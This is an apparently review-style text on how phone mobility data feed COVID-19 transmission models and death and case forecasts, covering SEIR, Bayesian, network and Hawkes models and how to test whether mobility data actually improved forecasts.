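The infection fatality rate (IFR) is the share of infected people who die, and w(l) is the share of those deaths that occur l days after infection. The weights here apply to infections, whereas Woody and colleagues applied such weights directly to movement.

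Suppose L and G are both four days and β is 0.49. The reproduction number is then 1.96, and infections double every week. When there are 10,000 new infections a day, movement falls overnight by 60% and stays at that level, which lowers the reproduction number to 0.78. One percent of infected people die, after a delay that follows Woody and colleagues' bell curve, centered on 23.5 days. The population is large enough that almost everyone remains susceptible.

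| Days after the fall in movement | New infections per day | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 (10,000 just before) | 11 |
| 7 | 4,180 | 23 |
| 14 | 3,460 | 41 |
| 21 | 2,830 | 54 |
| 28 | 2,320 | 48 |
| 35 | 1,890 | 38 |
| 42 | 1,550 | 31 |

Deaths keep rising for about three weeks and almost quintuple, because they come from infections that occurred while the epidemic was still growing. Six weeks after the fall, infections are 85% lower, but deaths are still almost three times as high as on the first day. A forecaster looking only at deaths in the second week would see no sign that the epidemic had started to shrink.

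### Fitting the transmission rate to county deaths

Researchers can't observe infections directly, so they look for a transmission rate that reproduces the reported deaths, but very different rates can do so. In *Mobility-Guided Estimation of COVID-19 Transmission Rates*, Parker and Pianykh (2021) show two that fit deaths in Montgomery County, Maryland, about equally well. One falls slowly and steadily, while the other drops sharply at the lockdown and then rises gradually as businesses reopen. Modelers usually choose between such curves by penalizing rapid changes in the transmission rate, which favors the first curve and leads to forecasts that are too low after a reopening.

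Parker and Pianykh used mobility to choose instead. They measured it by the number of visits to places in SafeGraph's data and assumed that:

% change in transmission rate = factor × % change in mobility

With a factor of 0.89, a 10% fall in visits lowers transmission by 8.9%. The factor can change from week to week because masks and shorter visits make the same trip less risky. The model penalizes large changes in the factor rather than in the transmission rate. This seems more realistic for spring 2020, when transmission could halve within days but the risk of a typical visit probably changed more slowly.

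They fitted the model to daily deaths in the 25 US counties with the most deaths, from each county's first death to the end of May 2020. They considered deaths more reliable than cases, which depended on how many tests were available. They found that models of whole states often gave no stable relationship. In California, rural areas reopened first, with little effect on transmission, so a state model would have underestimated how much reopening the cities would increase transmission.

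Over the next five weeks, the model overestimated deaths in the 25 counties by 5.0%, while the paper's best model without mobility underestimated them by 32.5%. The test was more realistic than many others because the forecasts held the factor and the latest seven-day average of mobility constant, so they did not depend on knowing future movement.

The result still has two weaknesses. It measures bias, in which overestimates in some counties cancel underestimates in others, so the typical error for one county may be much larger than 5%. Also, the model without mobility used the penalty that Parker and Pianykh had identified as a source of underestimates, so some of the improvement may come from dropping that penalty.

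The time between infection and death in the model is also unclear. The text gives an average of 18 days, including 6 days of incubation. But the listed rates imply about 5 days before a person becomes infectious, 9 days of infection, 8 in hospital and 8 in critical care, or 30 in total. A 12-day error in the delay would link deaths to the wrong weeks of movement.

The estimated factor was about 0.89 during and just after the lockdowns. It fell to a median of 0.67 in the third week after them, then rose to 0.72 in the fifth week and 0.78 in the ninth. Parker and Pianykh attribute the fall to social distancing and the rise to its relaxation. The estimates for the latest weeks are the least certain. Few of the deaths from infections in those weeks have occurred when the model is fitted, so the penalty largely determines the estimates. In several counties, mostly in Massachusetts, transmission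 seemed to fall even as mobility rose.

### A hidden factor for behavior that phones do not record

Liu, Vikram and colleagues, in *Estimating the Changing Infection Rate of COVID-19 Using Bayesian Models of Mobility*, separated movement from other behavior more explicitly. Their infection rate has two parts:

β(t) = softplus(weighted mobility + b) · π(t)

The weighted mobility combines five of Google's six categories, leaving out time at home. The constant b is a base level, and the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), keeps the rate above zero. The hidden factor π(t) is a curve that falls once and does not rise again. In each county, the data determine when it falls, by how much and how quickly. It is meant to cover masks, distancing and anything else that phone data do not capture.

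The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as a fatality rate of around 0.7%, and narrows the ranges using the data. It is also hierarchical, pooling information across counties about the disease and which kinds of trips matter, while giving each county its own overall sensitivity to mobility. The model includes an additional group for isolated people, who infect others at a much lower rate.

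Liu and colleagues also changed the distribution of the time people spend in each group. In a basic SEIR model these times follow an exponential distribution, in which short stays are the most common. If the average time from becoming infectious to death were 12 days, 22% of deaths would occur within the first three. Splitting the period into two consecutive stages averaging 6 days each, as they did with their groups, lowers that share to 9%. They warn that a model with the wrong delay will probably compensate with wrong values for other parameters, including transmission.

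They fitted the model to deaths in the 25 most populous US counties up to April 22, 2020, and forecast the next 7, 14 and 28 days. The table shows the average logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the actual number of deaths on a day. Values closer to zero are better, and an increase of 0.1 means the probability was about 10% higher.

| What changes the infection rate | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days |
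|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.33 | −4.64 | −4.97 |
| Mobility, categories combined into one index | −3.19 | −3.40 | −3.80 |
| Mobility, five separate categories | −2.95 | −3.11 | −3.47 |
| Hidden factor | −2.97 | −3.10 | −3.18 |
| Hidden factor and five categories | −2.83 | −2.93 | −3.09 |

Any model that let transmission change did far better than one that did not. Comparing the last two rows is more useful because it shows what mobility adds to a model that already lets transmission change. With mobility, the forecast probability of the actual outcome was 15% higher at 7 days, 18% higher at 14 days and 10% higher at 28 days. These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the forecasts used mobility recorded during the test period. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter little because deaths lag infections by weeks, but that argument is weaker at 28 days than at 7.

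The hidden factor improved forecasts more at longer horizons. Adding it to the model with five categories raised the probability that the model assigned to the observed outcome by 13% at 7 days and 47% at 28 days. Movement began to recover in late April and May, so the models that relied on mobility alone predicted that deaths would rise again, but deaths kept falling in most places. The hidden factor let the full model attribute part of the earlier fall in transmission to something other than movement. This made its forecasts less sensitive to the recovery in movement and widened its prediction intervals.

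The hidden factor is harder to interpret. People began to stay home, wash their hands and avoid crowds all within a few weeks, so the death data cannot cleanly separate the effects of these changes. The factor therefore reflects masks and distancing, but also better isolation of sick people, any seasonal effect and errors in the mobility data. It cannot represent people becoming less careful, because it can only fall. Parker and Pianykh found that the risk per visit rose again after the third week, although their factor also includes the effects of anything their model leaves out.

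Because deaths lag infections, a model with only a hidden factor detects changes in transmission late. Such a model gave some badly wrong forecasts when it misestimated the drop in infections. Liu and colleagues therefore present mobility as an early signal and the hidden factor as a correction to it.

### Infections in particular places

Parker and Pianykh summarized movement in a county with one or a few indices, as did Liu and colleagues. Chang, Pierson and colleagues used the flows themselves in *Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening*. Their model covers 10 large US metropolitan areas with 98 million people. It tracks the number of susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed people in each census block group, and residents of different block groups can infect each other when they visit the same place in the same hour.

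The model takes as input the number of visitors from each block group to each of about 553,000 places in every hour. SafeGraph did not supply these numbers, so Chang and colleagues estimated them by iterative proportional fitting. They started with the average pattern of visits from earlier months and scaled it repeatedly until its totals matched the number of people out from each block group and the number of visitors at each place in that hour. This produced 5.4 billion nonzero estimates for March 1 to May 2, 2020. Any bias in the phone panel carries over into these estimates, which the model treats as numbers of people.

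A susceptible visitor's chance of infection during an hour at a place is:

chance = ψ · d² · (infectious visitors) / (floor area)

Here d is the fraction of the hour that a typical visitor stays, and ψ is a constant that is the same for all places in the metropolitan area. Halving a shop's floor area doubles the risk if the number of infectious visitors stays the same. That number depends on infection levels in the block groups the visitors come from, as in the formula for importation pressure. Another term covers infections at home and elsewhere.

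The model has only three unknown numbers in each metropolitan area: the rate of infection outside the listed places, the share of people already exposed on March 1, and ψ. None changes over time, so in the model the slowdown of the epidemic has to come from movement.

Chang and colleagues fitted the model to confirmed cases, not deaths. They assumed that authorities detected 10% of infections, seven days after a person became infectious. To test the model, they fitted it to cases up to April 14 and predicted those from April 15 to May 9. Its average error was 58% of the error of a similar model that used only the total number of visits in each hour. Both models were more accurate than one without mobility.

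The comparison supports using detailed data, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing where visitors lived, because the simpler model also lacked floor area and length of stay. As in the test by Liu and colleagues, the predictions used mobility from the test period, so they do not measure real forecasting accuracy. Assuming that detection stayed at 10% is another weakness, because more testing can raise confirmed cases without any increase in infections.

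This model's main advantage is that it can simulate detailed policies. For Chicago, it predicted that limiting every place to 20% of its maximum occupancy would prevent more than 80% of the new infections expected after a full reopening, while eliminating 42% of visits. Such results depend heavily on the formula for infection risk. The review *What's next* points out that the role of crowding in a SafeGraph model of this kind was assumed rather than found. The model also predicted more infections in poorer neighborhoods without using income data. This agrees with reported disparities and is some evidence that the model's structure is sound.

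In *Supporting COVID-19 policy response with large-scale mobility-based modeling*, Chang, Wilson and colleagues adapted a later version of the model for the Virginia Department of Health and fitted it to daily deaths in three metropolitan areas. They assumed that authorities reported each death exactly 18 days after the person became infectious. Unlike the first version, this one lets transmission outside the listed places change by up to 30% over two months, and it includes mask use, which replaces part of the hidden factor with something that surveys can measure. The mask term is (1 − e · p)², where e is the effectiveness of masks and p is the share of people wearing them. If masks were 50% effective and 60% of people wore them, transmission would be about half as high.

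The Virginia version also shows that deaths are a less stable measure of infections than they seem. It used an initial fatality rate of 0.68%, which nearly halved by the summer of 2020. By comparing reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, the researchers estimated that authorities identified about 20% of COVID-19 deaths at the start of the pandemic and 60% to 80% after June. On these figures, 1,000 reported deaths would correspond to roughly 735,000 infections at the start and, if 70% of deaths were identified, about 420,000 later. A model that kept the early ratio would overestimate later infections because reporting had improved.

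### Hawkes processes

A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for some time afterward. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For an epidemic, the expected number of new cases on day t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ R(j) · w(t − j)

The sum runs over all earlier cases. The constant μ covers infections from outside, R(j) is the number of people whom case j infects on average, and w spreads those infections over the following days. For example, if 10 people tested positive five days ago, R is 1.5 and 20% of secondary cases appear exactly five days later, they add 3 expected cases today. While few people are immune, a suitable choice of w makes the process behave much like an SEIR model. The process has fewer parts to specify than an SEIR model because it works directly with reported events.

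Chiang, Liu and Mohler made R depend on mobility:

R = exp(θ₁ · x₁ + θ₂ · x₂ + …)

Each x is a Google mobility index from some days earlier, and θ measures its effect. *Hawkes process modeling of COVID-19 with mobility leading indicators and spatial covariates* (Chiang, Liu and Mohler, 2021) fits separate models to cases and deaths in US counties. The best lag was 14 days for cases and 21 days for deaths. When a forecast needs mobility data that are not yet available, the paper uses the latest value for the same weekday.

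The version for deaths treats each death as if it caused later deaths. This works because deaths rise and fall at about the same rate as the infections behind them, as long as the fatality rate and the delay from infection to death stay the same. R is then the number of deaths that follow each death one round of infection later.

The study includes the same model with a constant R, so readers can see the gain from mobility. The table shows the mean absolute error per county in death forecasts.

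| Counties, by total deaths | Horizon | Constant R | With mobility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 7 days | 8.49 | 7.19 | −15% |
| Top 10% | 14 days | 17.38 | 13.40 | −23% |
| Top 10% | 28 days | 47.13 | 33.30 | −29% |
| Top 25% to 50% | 7 days | 1.04 | 1.01 | −3% |
| Top 25% to 50% | 14 days | 1.98 | 1.78 | −10% |
| Top 25% to 50% | 28 days | 4.32 | 3.74 | −13% |

The gains grow with the forecast horizon and are larger than those for cases, which were 6%, 9% and 13% in the top tenth of counties. Both patterns would be expected, because changes in movement precede deaths by longer than they precede cases. Adding county characteristics such as median age and population density made little further difference.

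However, a model with a constant R is easy to outperform because it cannot follow changes in transmission. A fairer baseline would let R change with recent deaths but not with mobility, like the hidden factor of Liu and colleagues. The error in total deaths across counties also improved less consistently. At 28 days, it fell from 49% to 33% for the top tenth of counties but rose from 44% to 53% for the top quarter. Also at 28 days, an SEIR model from Johns Hopkins University, which also uses mobility, had the lowest average error for the top tenth, at 29.55 deaths. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this model benefited from the CDC's published estimates of delays and fatality rates.

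*Predicting COVID-19 Spread from Large-Scale Mobility Data* (Schwabe, Persson and Feuerriegel, 2021) presents a Hawkes model that uses flows from the Swiss mobile operator Swisscom, covering about 1.5 billion trips between February and April 2020. It predicts cases, not deaths, in the 26 Swiss cantons 5 to 21 days ahead. In the model, trips within a canton change R, and trips between cantons bring in new cases. The model estimates these imported cases with the formula for importation pressure.

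They report that their model outperformed the best alternative, a neural network, by 15.52%. The root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 13.34 cases for their model and 15.41 for the network. The network's error was therefore about 15.5% higher than their model's, and their model's error was 13.4% lower than the network's. All the models had the same mobility data, so the improvement measures the benefit of the Hawkes model and not of mobility.

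In the study's other comparisons, removing travel between cantons raised the error by only 2.6%, less than the 3.1% from removing temperature. Replacing Swisscom's data with Google's index raised it by 10.6%, but the Google version also lacked travel between cantons, which the index does not record. The Google version's error was about 8% higher than that of the Swisscom version without that travel. Schwabe and colleagues did not test a version without any mobility data.

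The model was also tested by leaving out one canton at a time rather than later weeks. It could therefore use data from the same wave in the other 25 cantons to learn how movement related to cases. A forecaster in March 2020 did not have that information.

### Advantages and risks compared with direct regression

With a direct regression, the forecaster has to estimate the delay between movement and death from the data or impose it through a lag or kernel. A transmission model also needs this delay, but its components can come from clinical studies of incubation, illness and death. The model can then work with only a few weeks of local deaths, which is all that forecasters have early in an epidemic. It also lets infections multiply over time and slows the epidemic as people become immune. An ordinary regression lets infections multiply only if the forecaster puts mobility in the right place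 in the equation.

A transmission model also lets a forecaster run scenarios by changing movement from a given date, keeping everything else the same and calculating the deaths. It separates the effect of movement on infections from people's reactions to the epidemic better than a regression does, but not completely, because the estimated effect of mobility still includes other precautions that people adopted in the same weeks.

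The main risk is that the function linking movement to transmission is wrong, and researchers have used quite different ones. If visits fall by half, transmission falls by 50% under simple proportionality and by about 45% with the factor of 0.89. In the network model of Chang and colleagues, infections at places fall by 75% if every place loses half its visitors, because the numbers of susceptible and infectious visitors both halve.

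Even a modest difference matters because infections multiply. The next table shows the example of a 60% fall in movement with a factor of 1, as before, and with the highest and lowest median factors that Parker and Pianykh estimated.

| Factor | Fall in transmission | New reproduction number | Deaths per day after 21 days | Deaths per day after 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.78 | 54 | 31 |
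| 0.89 | 53% | 0.91 | 57 | 47 |
| 0.67 | 40% | 1.17 | 64 | 101 |

After three weeks, the three forecasts differ by less than a fifth, because most deaths by then come from infections that occurred before movement fell. After six weeks, the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest, and one shows deaths rising while the other two show them falling. A good three-week forecast is therefore weak evidence that the function is right. The death data that would correct the function also arrive weeks after the forecaster needs them.

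The function may also differ between places and over time. Researchers at Apple examined a year of data from 94% of US counties and found that the strong early link between mobility and infection rates was not robust outside large metropolitan areas. Their results also depended on how flexible the model was. A forecaster can allow for this by running the model with many plausible values of the factor, as with uncertain future movement. In the example, the prediction interval at six weeks would span at least 31 to 101 deaths per day. This is too wide for planning hospital staff, but it accurately reflects what the movement data can predict.

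## Testing whether mobility data improved the forecast

A model that uses phone data can forecast deaths well even if the data contribute nothing. Neither Woody and colleagues nor Toutiaee and colleagues ruled this out, because they did not also run their models without the phone data. Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly for forecasts of cases rather than deaths. Their results range from no improvement to errors many times smaller.

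### What a fair test includes

An ablation needs at least three sets of forecasts for the same places and dates: one from a naive baseline, one from the model without mobility data, and one from the model with it. A fourth set, from the model with scrambled mobility data, shows whether the model benefits from the information in the data or just from having another input. The table gives hypothetical average WIS per state for forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead.

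| Forecast | Average WIS | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's deaths | 70 | – |
| Model with past cases and deaths | 56 | −20% |
| Same model plus scrambled mobility | 55 | −21% |
| Same model plus real mobility | 52 | −26% |

The full model's score is 18 points lower than the baseline's, but 14 of those points come from cases and deaths. Adding real mobility data lowers the score by the other 4 points, or 7%. Scrambled mobility data lowers it by 1, so movement itself probably accounts for about 3 of those 4 points. Reporting only the comparison with the baseline would make the phone data look far more useful than they were.

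The researcher has to train the model both with and without mobility data, each time from scratch and with equally careful tuning. Switching off the mobility input in a finished model exaggerates the input's value, because training has adjusted the other weights to work with it. The error would rise even if a model trained without mobility data could forecast deaths equally well.

The simplest way to scramble mobility data is to shuffle the weeks. The real data easily beat the shuffled data, because movement changes gradually, as deaths do, while the shuffled series jumps around. A stricter test shifts the whole series by several months, which keeps its gradual rises and falls but breaks its link with the epidemic. Researchers can also give each state another state's mobility, a variant of the earlier check with shuffled flow origins. If forecasts for Ohio are just as good with Oregon's mobility,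 the model is using only a national pattern. Repeating the scrambling at least a hundred times shows how often meaningless data do as well as the real data.

Shifting the mobility data by a few weeks helps check the mechanism. If movement affects deaths through infections, the forecast error should be lowest with movement from three to four weeks before the deaths, or somewhat earlier if the data list deaths by date of report. If movement in the same week works just as well, the model may mostly reflect people's reaction to the outbreak.

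A single forecast date proves little, so the researcher repeats the comparison from successive dates, each time training both versions only on the data available by then. A year of weekly forecasts gives 52 dates but perhaps only a dozen or so independent tests. Four-week forecasts made in consecutive weeks overlap by three weeks, so one unexpected turn in the epidemic affects both. Deaths in different states also tend to rise and fall together in national waves. Comparing the two versions date by date makes the best use of the data, because both face the same unexpected turns. The researcher should also report each forecast horizon separately, since this week's movement has little bearing on next week's deaths.

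### The standard set by the US hub

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, by Cramer and colleagues, gives the scores a new model of US deaths has to beat. It covers 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

| Horizon | Baseline's average WIS | Models that beat the baseline | Their average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 11 | 24.9 to 34.3 |
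| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 19 | 39.9 to 65.2 |

The baseline is harder to beat one week ahead, because deaths usually change little in a week. At four weeks, the 19 models had between 7% and 43% less error than the baseline, so a claim that a mobility model "beats the baseline" is not very informative without the size of the gain.

Ten of the 18 models that beat the baseline used data other than cases, hospitalizations and deaths, such as demographics or mobility. But the models differed in too many other ways for the evaluation to show whether mobility data helped. Some teams also changed their models during the evaluation.

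Mobility data could also help in a way that ordinary ablations miss, because a model that uses it may be no more accurate on its own but still improve an ensemble by making different mistakes from the other models. If 100 people die and two models predict 120 and 90, their average of 105 is closer than either. A researcher could measure this benefit by comparing the ensemble's accuracy with and without the mobility model. Cramer and colleagues list this kind of diversity among the questions for further research.

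The hub's worst forecasts came when the trend was changing fast. In four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During the waves in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. An ablation should therefore divide the whole test period into phases of growth, stability and decline, and report scores for each. Scoring only the weeks of rapid change would reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic changes, even when none occur.

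### How much past movement reveals about later deaths

In *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2023) examined deaths directly, using transfer entropy rather than forecasts. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about another, and it does not require choosing a forecasting model.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If deaths next month are equally likely to rise or fall, the uncertainty is one bit. If a forecaster learns something that makes a rise 63% likely, about 0.95 bits remain, so the information has removed 5% of the uncertainty. If it makes a rise 69% likely, it has removed about 11%. Transfer entropy applies this to deaths whose own past is already known:

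transfer entropy = H(D(t) | D(t−l)) − H(D(t) | D(t−l), M(t−l))

H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known, D is deaths, M is movement and l is the lag in weeks. The first term is the uncertainty about this week's deaths given deaths l weeks ago, and the second is the uncertainty given both deaths and movement l weeks ago. Dividing the difference by the first term gives the share of the uncertainty that knowing movement removes.

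Short series can seem related by chance. To correct for this, Delussu and colleagues shuffled the target series 500 times, recalculated the transfer entropy each time and subtracted the average from the original value. They counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

Delussu and colleagues applied the method to weekly data from September 2020 to July 2021 for 233 provinces in Austria, France, Italy and Spain. The movement data came from Facebook users. Short-range movement is the share of users who moved within a map square, and mid-range movement is the share who moved between squares in the same province. Contact rates came from Meta's Colocation Maps. As a benchmark, they repeated the calculation with reported cases, which are bound to carry information about deaths. The table shows the percentage of provinces in which each series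 added significant information about deaths.

| Weeks earlier | Cases | Contact rates | Short-range movement | Mid-range movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 69% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 4 | 46% | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| 5 | 18% | 36% | 17% | 8% |
| 6 | 7% | 38% | 17% | 14% |
| 7 | 4% | 40% | 14% | 12% |
| 8 | 8% | 38% | 12% | 15% |

Neither short-range nor mid-range movement added significant information beyond what past deaths provided in more than 17% of provinces at any lag. When the target was cases instead of deaths, mid-range movement added significant information in up to 27% of provinces and contact rates in up to 35%. Google's measure of time spent at home gave results similar to those for short-range movement.

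Cases are by far the best guide to deaths two or three weeks later, but from five weeks onward contact rates add information in more provinces than cases do. This fits the delay between infection and death, and it suggests that phone data are most useful at long horizons. Delussu and colleagues instead emphasize the comparison between the best lag for cases and the best lag for mobility, where cases are much more informative. In provinces with a significant result, mobility and contact rates reduced uncertainty about deaths by 4% to 6% on average, compared with 11% for cases two weeks earlier.

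The method has weaknesses that could make movement look more or less useful than it is. It represents past deaths by a single weekly count from four weeks earlier. That count doesn't show whether deaths were rising or falling, but movement may. A real forecaster would see the trend in the death counts, so movement might add less than these figures suggest. The method could also easily miss a modest relationship, because it had to estimate a distribution over 8,000 possible combinations of three variables from fewer than 50 weekly values per province. The calculation also describes the same weeks it was fitted to, rather than forecasting new ones.

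Noise in small areas may have hidden some of the signal. When Delussu and colleagues combined provinces into larger regions, a larger share of the results became significant. Mid-range movement added information about cases in all 12 French regions they studied, although the average amount was not much higher than in the provinces. Results also varied widely between places. Short-range movement seven weeks earlier added information about deaths in 16 of the 42 Spanish provinces, about half of all provinces with significant results in the four countries.

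Delussu and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict where the data would be informative. Short-range movement worked better in large, populous provinces where few people commute in or out. When many people commute, much of the relevant contact happens outside the province, and a measure of local movement misses it. The usefulness of contact rates depended less on geography and more on the number of deaths and a stable sample of Facebook users. Contact rates seem the better choice for forecasting deaths when both kinds of data are available.

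### Case forecasts with and without mobility

The group that had compared mobility datasets in US counties later tested how long the benefit of mobility data lasted. In *Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) ran an ablation on case forecasts. For each county and forecast horizon, they fitted one linear regression with past cases only and another with past cases and mobility. They trained each model on 60 days, tested it on the next 28 and moved the window forward, which gave 170 pairs of training and test periods between March and November 2020. They repeated this for ten datasets from Apple, Google, Descartes Labs and SafeGraph.

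The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual cases across counties, which is 1 if the model puts the counties in the right order. For forecasts at least seven days ahead, the effect of adding mobility changed several times within six months.

| Test dates in 2020 | Effect of mobility on the rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Mid-May to early June | Negative |
| Mid-June to mid-August | Up to +0.3 |
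| Mid-August to September | None or negative |
| From October | Up to +0.1, more for visits to schools |

Mobility data improved the forecast more at longer horizons, and not at all for the next day. At its peak, the gain was about 0.3 with Apple's and Google's data, 0.2 with SafeGraph's flows and the Descartes index, and 0.1 with SafeGraph's visits to places. Each dataset covers different counties, so this ranking is not a clean comparison of the companies.

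A gain of 0.3 in correlation is large, but correlation does not measure the size of the errors. A model that predicted exactly twice the actual number of cases in every county would still have a correlation of 1. The results therefore show that mobility data helped for a while to identify which counties would have the most cases, but not how much closer the predictions were to the actual numbers.

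It is also unclear whether a forecaster could have achieved the gains at longer horizons. Abrar and colleagues used mobility data with a 10-day lag. If they counted the 10 days back from the target date, a 28-day forecast would use data from 18 days after the forecast date, which might partly explain why the gains grew with horizon. They also did not test scrambled mobility data, so any series that happened to rise and fall similarly that summer might have produced some of the two-month gain.

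Guo and colleagues tested neural networks on cases in 28 European countries and 49 US states. They trained the same models on four combinations of inputs: cases alone, cases and Google's workplace index, cases with deaths and hospitalizations, and all of these. The models forecast the next 12 days over a test period from July to mid-November 2022. Adding the workplace index made a significant difference in only one comparison, the root mean squared error for Europe. Adding deaths and hospitalizations clearly improved the forecasts in both regions. Once the models had those data, the workplace index did not significantly lower the mean absolute error.

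The researchers conclude that clinical data contain the information about mobility that the models need. The experiment doesn't establish this, because hospital data could improve case forecasts for reasons unrelated to movement, such as by correcting for changes in how many infected people get tested. The test period also put mobility data at a disadvantage. By 2022 Google's early-2020 baseline was badly out of date, and the test ran a month past Google's last update, so the final weeks may rest on filled-in values. The significance tests compared five training runs with different random starting points, so they show whether a difference is larger than the random variation between runs, but not whether it would hold in another season.

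The same study added graph layers to the network. A map of connections by distance lowered the mean absolute error by 0.04% on average, and a map that the network learned from the data lowered it by 0.22%. Using both maps raised the error by 3.21%. None of these changes was significant. Neither map came from phone flows, so the results are evidence about this type of network, not about the value of flows.

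### Tests in which mobility helped

The largest reported gains come from spring 2020. Researchers forecast cumulative cases up to 10 days ahead by predicting the daily growth rate from mobility over the previous 21 days, then ran the same model without mobility. For Los Angeles on April 15, the model predicted 12,650 cases with mobility and 30,716 without it, while the county reported 10,496. In small areas of Italy, the median percentage error 10 days ahead was 13% with mobility and 168% without it. In US counties, it was 21% and 79%. In China, mobility improved forecasts five days ahead but made no real difference at 10 days, when the error was about 130% with or without it.

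This was a true ablation, but the model without mobility was a weak baseline. It seems to have used little beyond each place's usual growth rate, so it could not predict that lockdowns would slow the epidemic. A model that based growth on its recent trend would have been a much stronger comparison. The forecasts also used mobility data from the 10 days they covered, which would not be available in advance, but this probably helped only a little because infections take about a week to appear in case counts. The error measure understates the errors because overestimates and underestimates offset each other, as in Parker and Pianykh's test.

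Vahedi and colleagues compared SafeGraph's phone data with Facebook's measures of movement and friendship in forecasts of county cases. They made forecasts from 14 dates between October 2020 and January 2021, which included the winter peak. Their base model used gradient boosting with each county's past cases, temperature and demographics. The other versions added movement within the county and recent cases in the counties connected to it. The table shows the errors of the one-week-ahead forecasts.

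| Version | Mean absolute error (cases per county) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.6 | 338 |
| With Facebook data | 64.3 | 308 |
| With SafeGraph data | 64.9 | 318 |
| With more SafeGraph data | 66.3 | 345 |

Both smaller sets of features lowered the average error by about 7%. Adding two more SafeGraph measures made the forecast worse and raised its root mean squared error above the base model's. The test can't separate the effect of the movement data from that of cases in connected counties, because the base model lacks both. Cases in neighboring counties are useful even without phone data, so a version that weighted them by distance would have shown whether the phone flows added anything.

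For case forecasts two to four weeks ahead, Vahedi and colleagues compared their models only with the US hub's baseline and ensemble. The table gives the average change in mean absolute error, where a minus sign means their model was more accurate.

| Horizon | SafeGraph model vs. baseline | Facebook model vs. baseline | SafeGraph model vs. ensemble | Facebook model vs. ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
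| 1 week | +7% | +4% | +19% | +16% |
| 2 weeks | −4% | −6% | +8% | +6% |
| 3 weeks | −14% | −13% | −2% | 0% |
| 4 weeks | −20% | −19% | −6% | −5% |

Beating the hub's ensemble four weeks ahead is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the mobility data were responsible. Errors also varied widely between forecast dates. On January 3, 2021, after the holidays had disrupted reporting, the SafeGraph model's one-week error was 51% higher than the baseline's. A week later, its four-week error was 47% lower than the baseline's. With only 14 dates, one or two such weeks can change the average considerably. The models also used mobility data up to the day before each forecast, although SafeGraph delivered its daily data about three days late.

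In the Facebook results, a fixed measure of which places are connected seems to have been at least as useful as a daily count of travelers. The friendship index measures how likely people in two counties are to be friends, and Vahedi and colleagues used the same values for the whole period, so changes in travel could not affect it. Yet recent change in cases among counties with many friendship ties was the second most important input in all 56 of the Facebook model's combinations of date and horizon. The equivalent input based on phone flows ranked second in only 11 of 56. The Facebook model did use some mobility data, however, on current movement within each county.

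Du, Dong and colleagues, in *Incorporating Variant Frequencies Data into Short-Term forecasting for COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, came closer to a fair test than most. They forecast weekly cases and deaths in every US state one to four weeks ahead, for 52 weeks from August 2020 to August 2021, using data that would have been available on each date. One LSTM network predicts cases or deaths, and a second predicts the inputs, including mobility, that the first needs for the following week. The forecasts therefore do not require future mobility data, although errors in the predicted inputs build up from week to week.

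Du and colleagues started with only epidemiological data, then added mobility data, surveys of people's behavior and climate data, one at a time. For cases, the version with only epidemiological data was the least accurate, and adding mobility and surveys consistently improved accuracy, especially at longer horizons. Climate data did not help over the year as a whole. For deaths, the versions with and without climate data were about equally accurate, but this comparison does not show how much mobility contributed.

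Du and colleagues also sorted each week in each state into one of five phases, based on how fast cases were growing. In the phase of fastest growth, their case forecasts were more accurate than the hub's ensemble more than 60% of the time at every horizon. The ensemble was better during stable periods and slow declines. One would hope for this pattern from a model with early signals, but the comparison used the complete model, so it does not show how much mobility data contributed. They also chose the best combination of inputs by its accuracy in the test year, which gave them an advantage over teams that had to submit forecasts at the time.

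The most recent favorable result is also about cases. In *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data*, Nazir, Shorfuzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested N-BEATS on national data for the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Brazil. N-BEATS is a neural network that builds a forecast from many small blocks, each working on the part of the series that earlier blocks have not explained. The same network was more accurate with Google's and Apple's mobility indices than without them, so this is a true ablation. But each country supplies only one national series, with a few large waves. The four countries therefore provide much less evidence than their hundreds of daily values suggest, particularly for a flexible network that can fit the shape of each wave.

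### Why the results differ

Abrar and colleagues found that mobility data stopped improving forecasts in August 2020, while Du and colleagues found the data useful for a year after that. Both groups forecast US cases, so neither the disease nor the country explains the difference, but their models may. Abrar and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression to 60 days of data from each county, and a single holiday or change in testing could distort the fit. Du and colleagues trained one network on all the states together, so it could learn from outbreaks elsewhere. State data are also less noisy, and Delussu and colleagues found clearer signals in larger areas. Running the county regression on state data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the size of the areas.

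Technical choices of this kind also affect graph neural networks. In *Leveraging graph neural networks and mobility data for COVID-19 forecasting*, Duarte, Moreira and colleagues (2025) studied mobility networks in Brazil and China and found that the networks' effectiveness depended largely on removing links from the graph and on the time step of the data. A single ablation can therefore rule out one way of using mobility data without showing that the data are useless.

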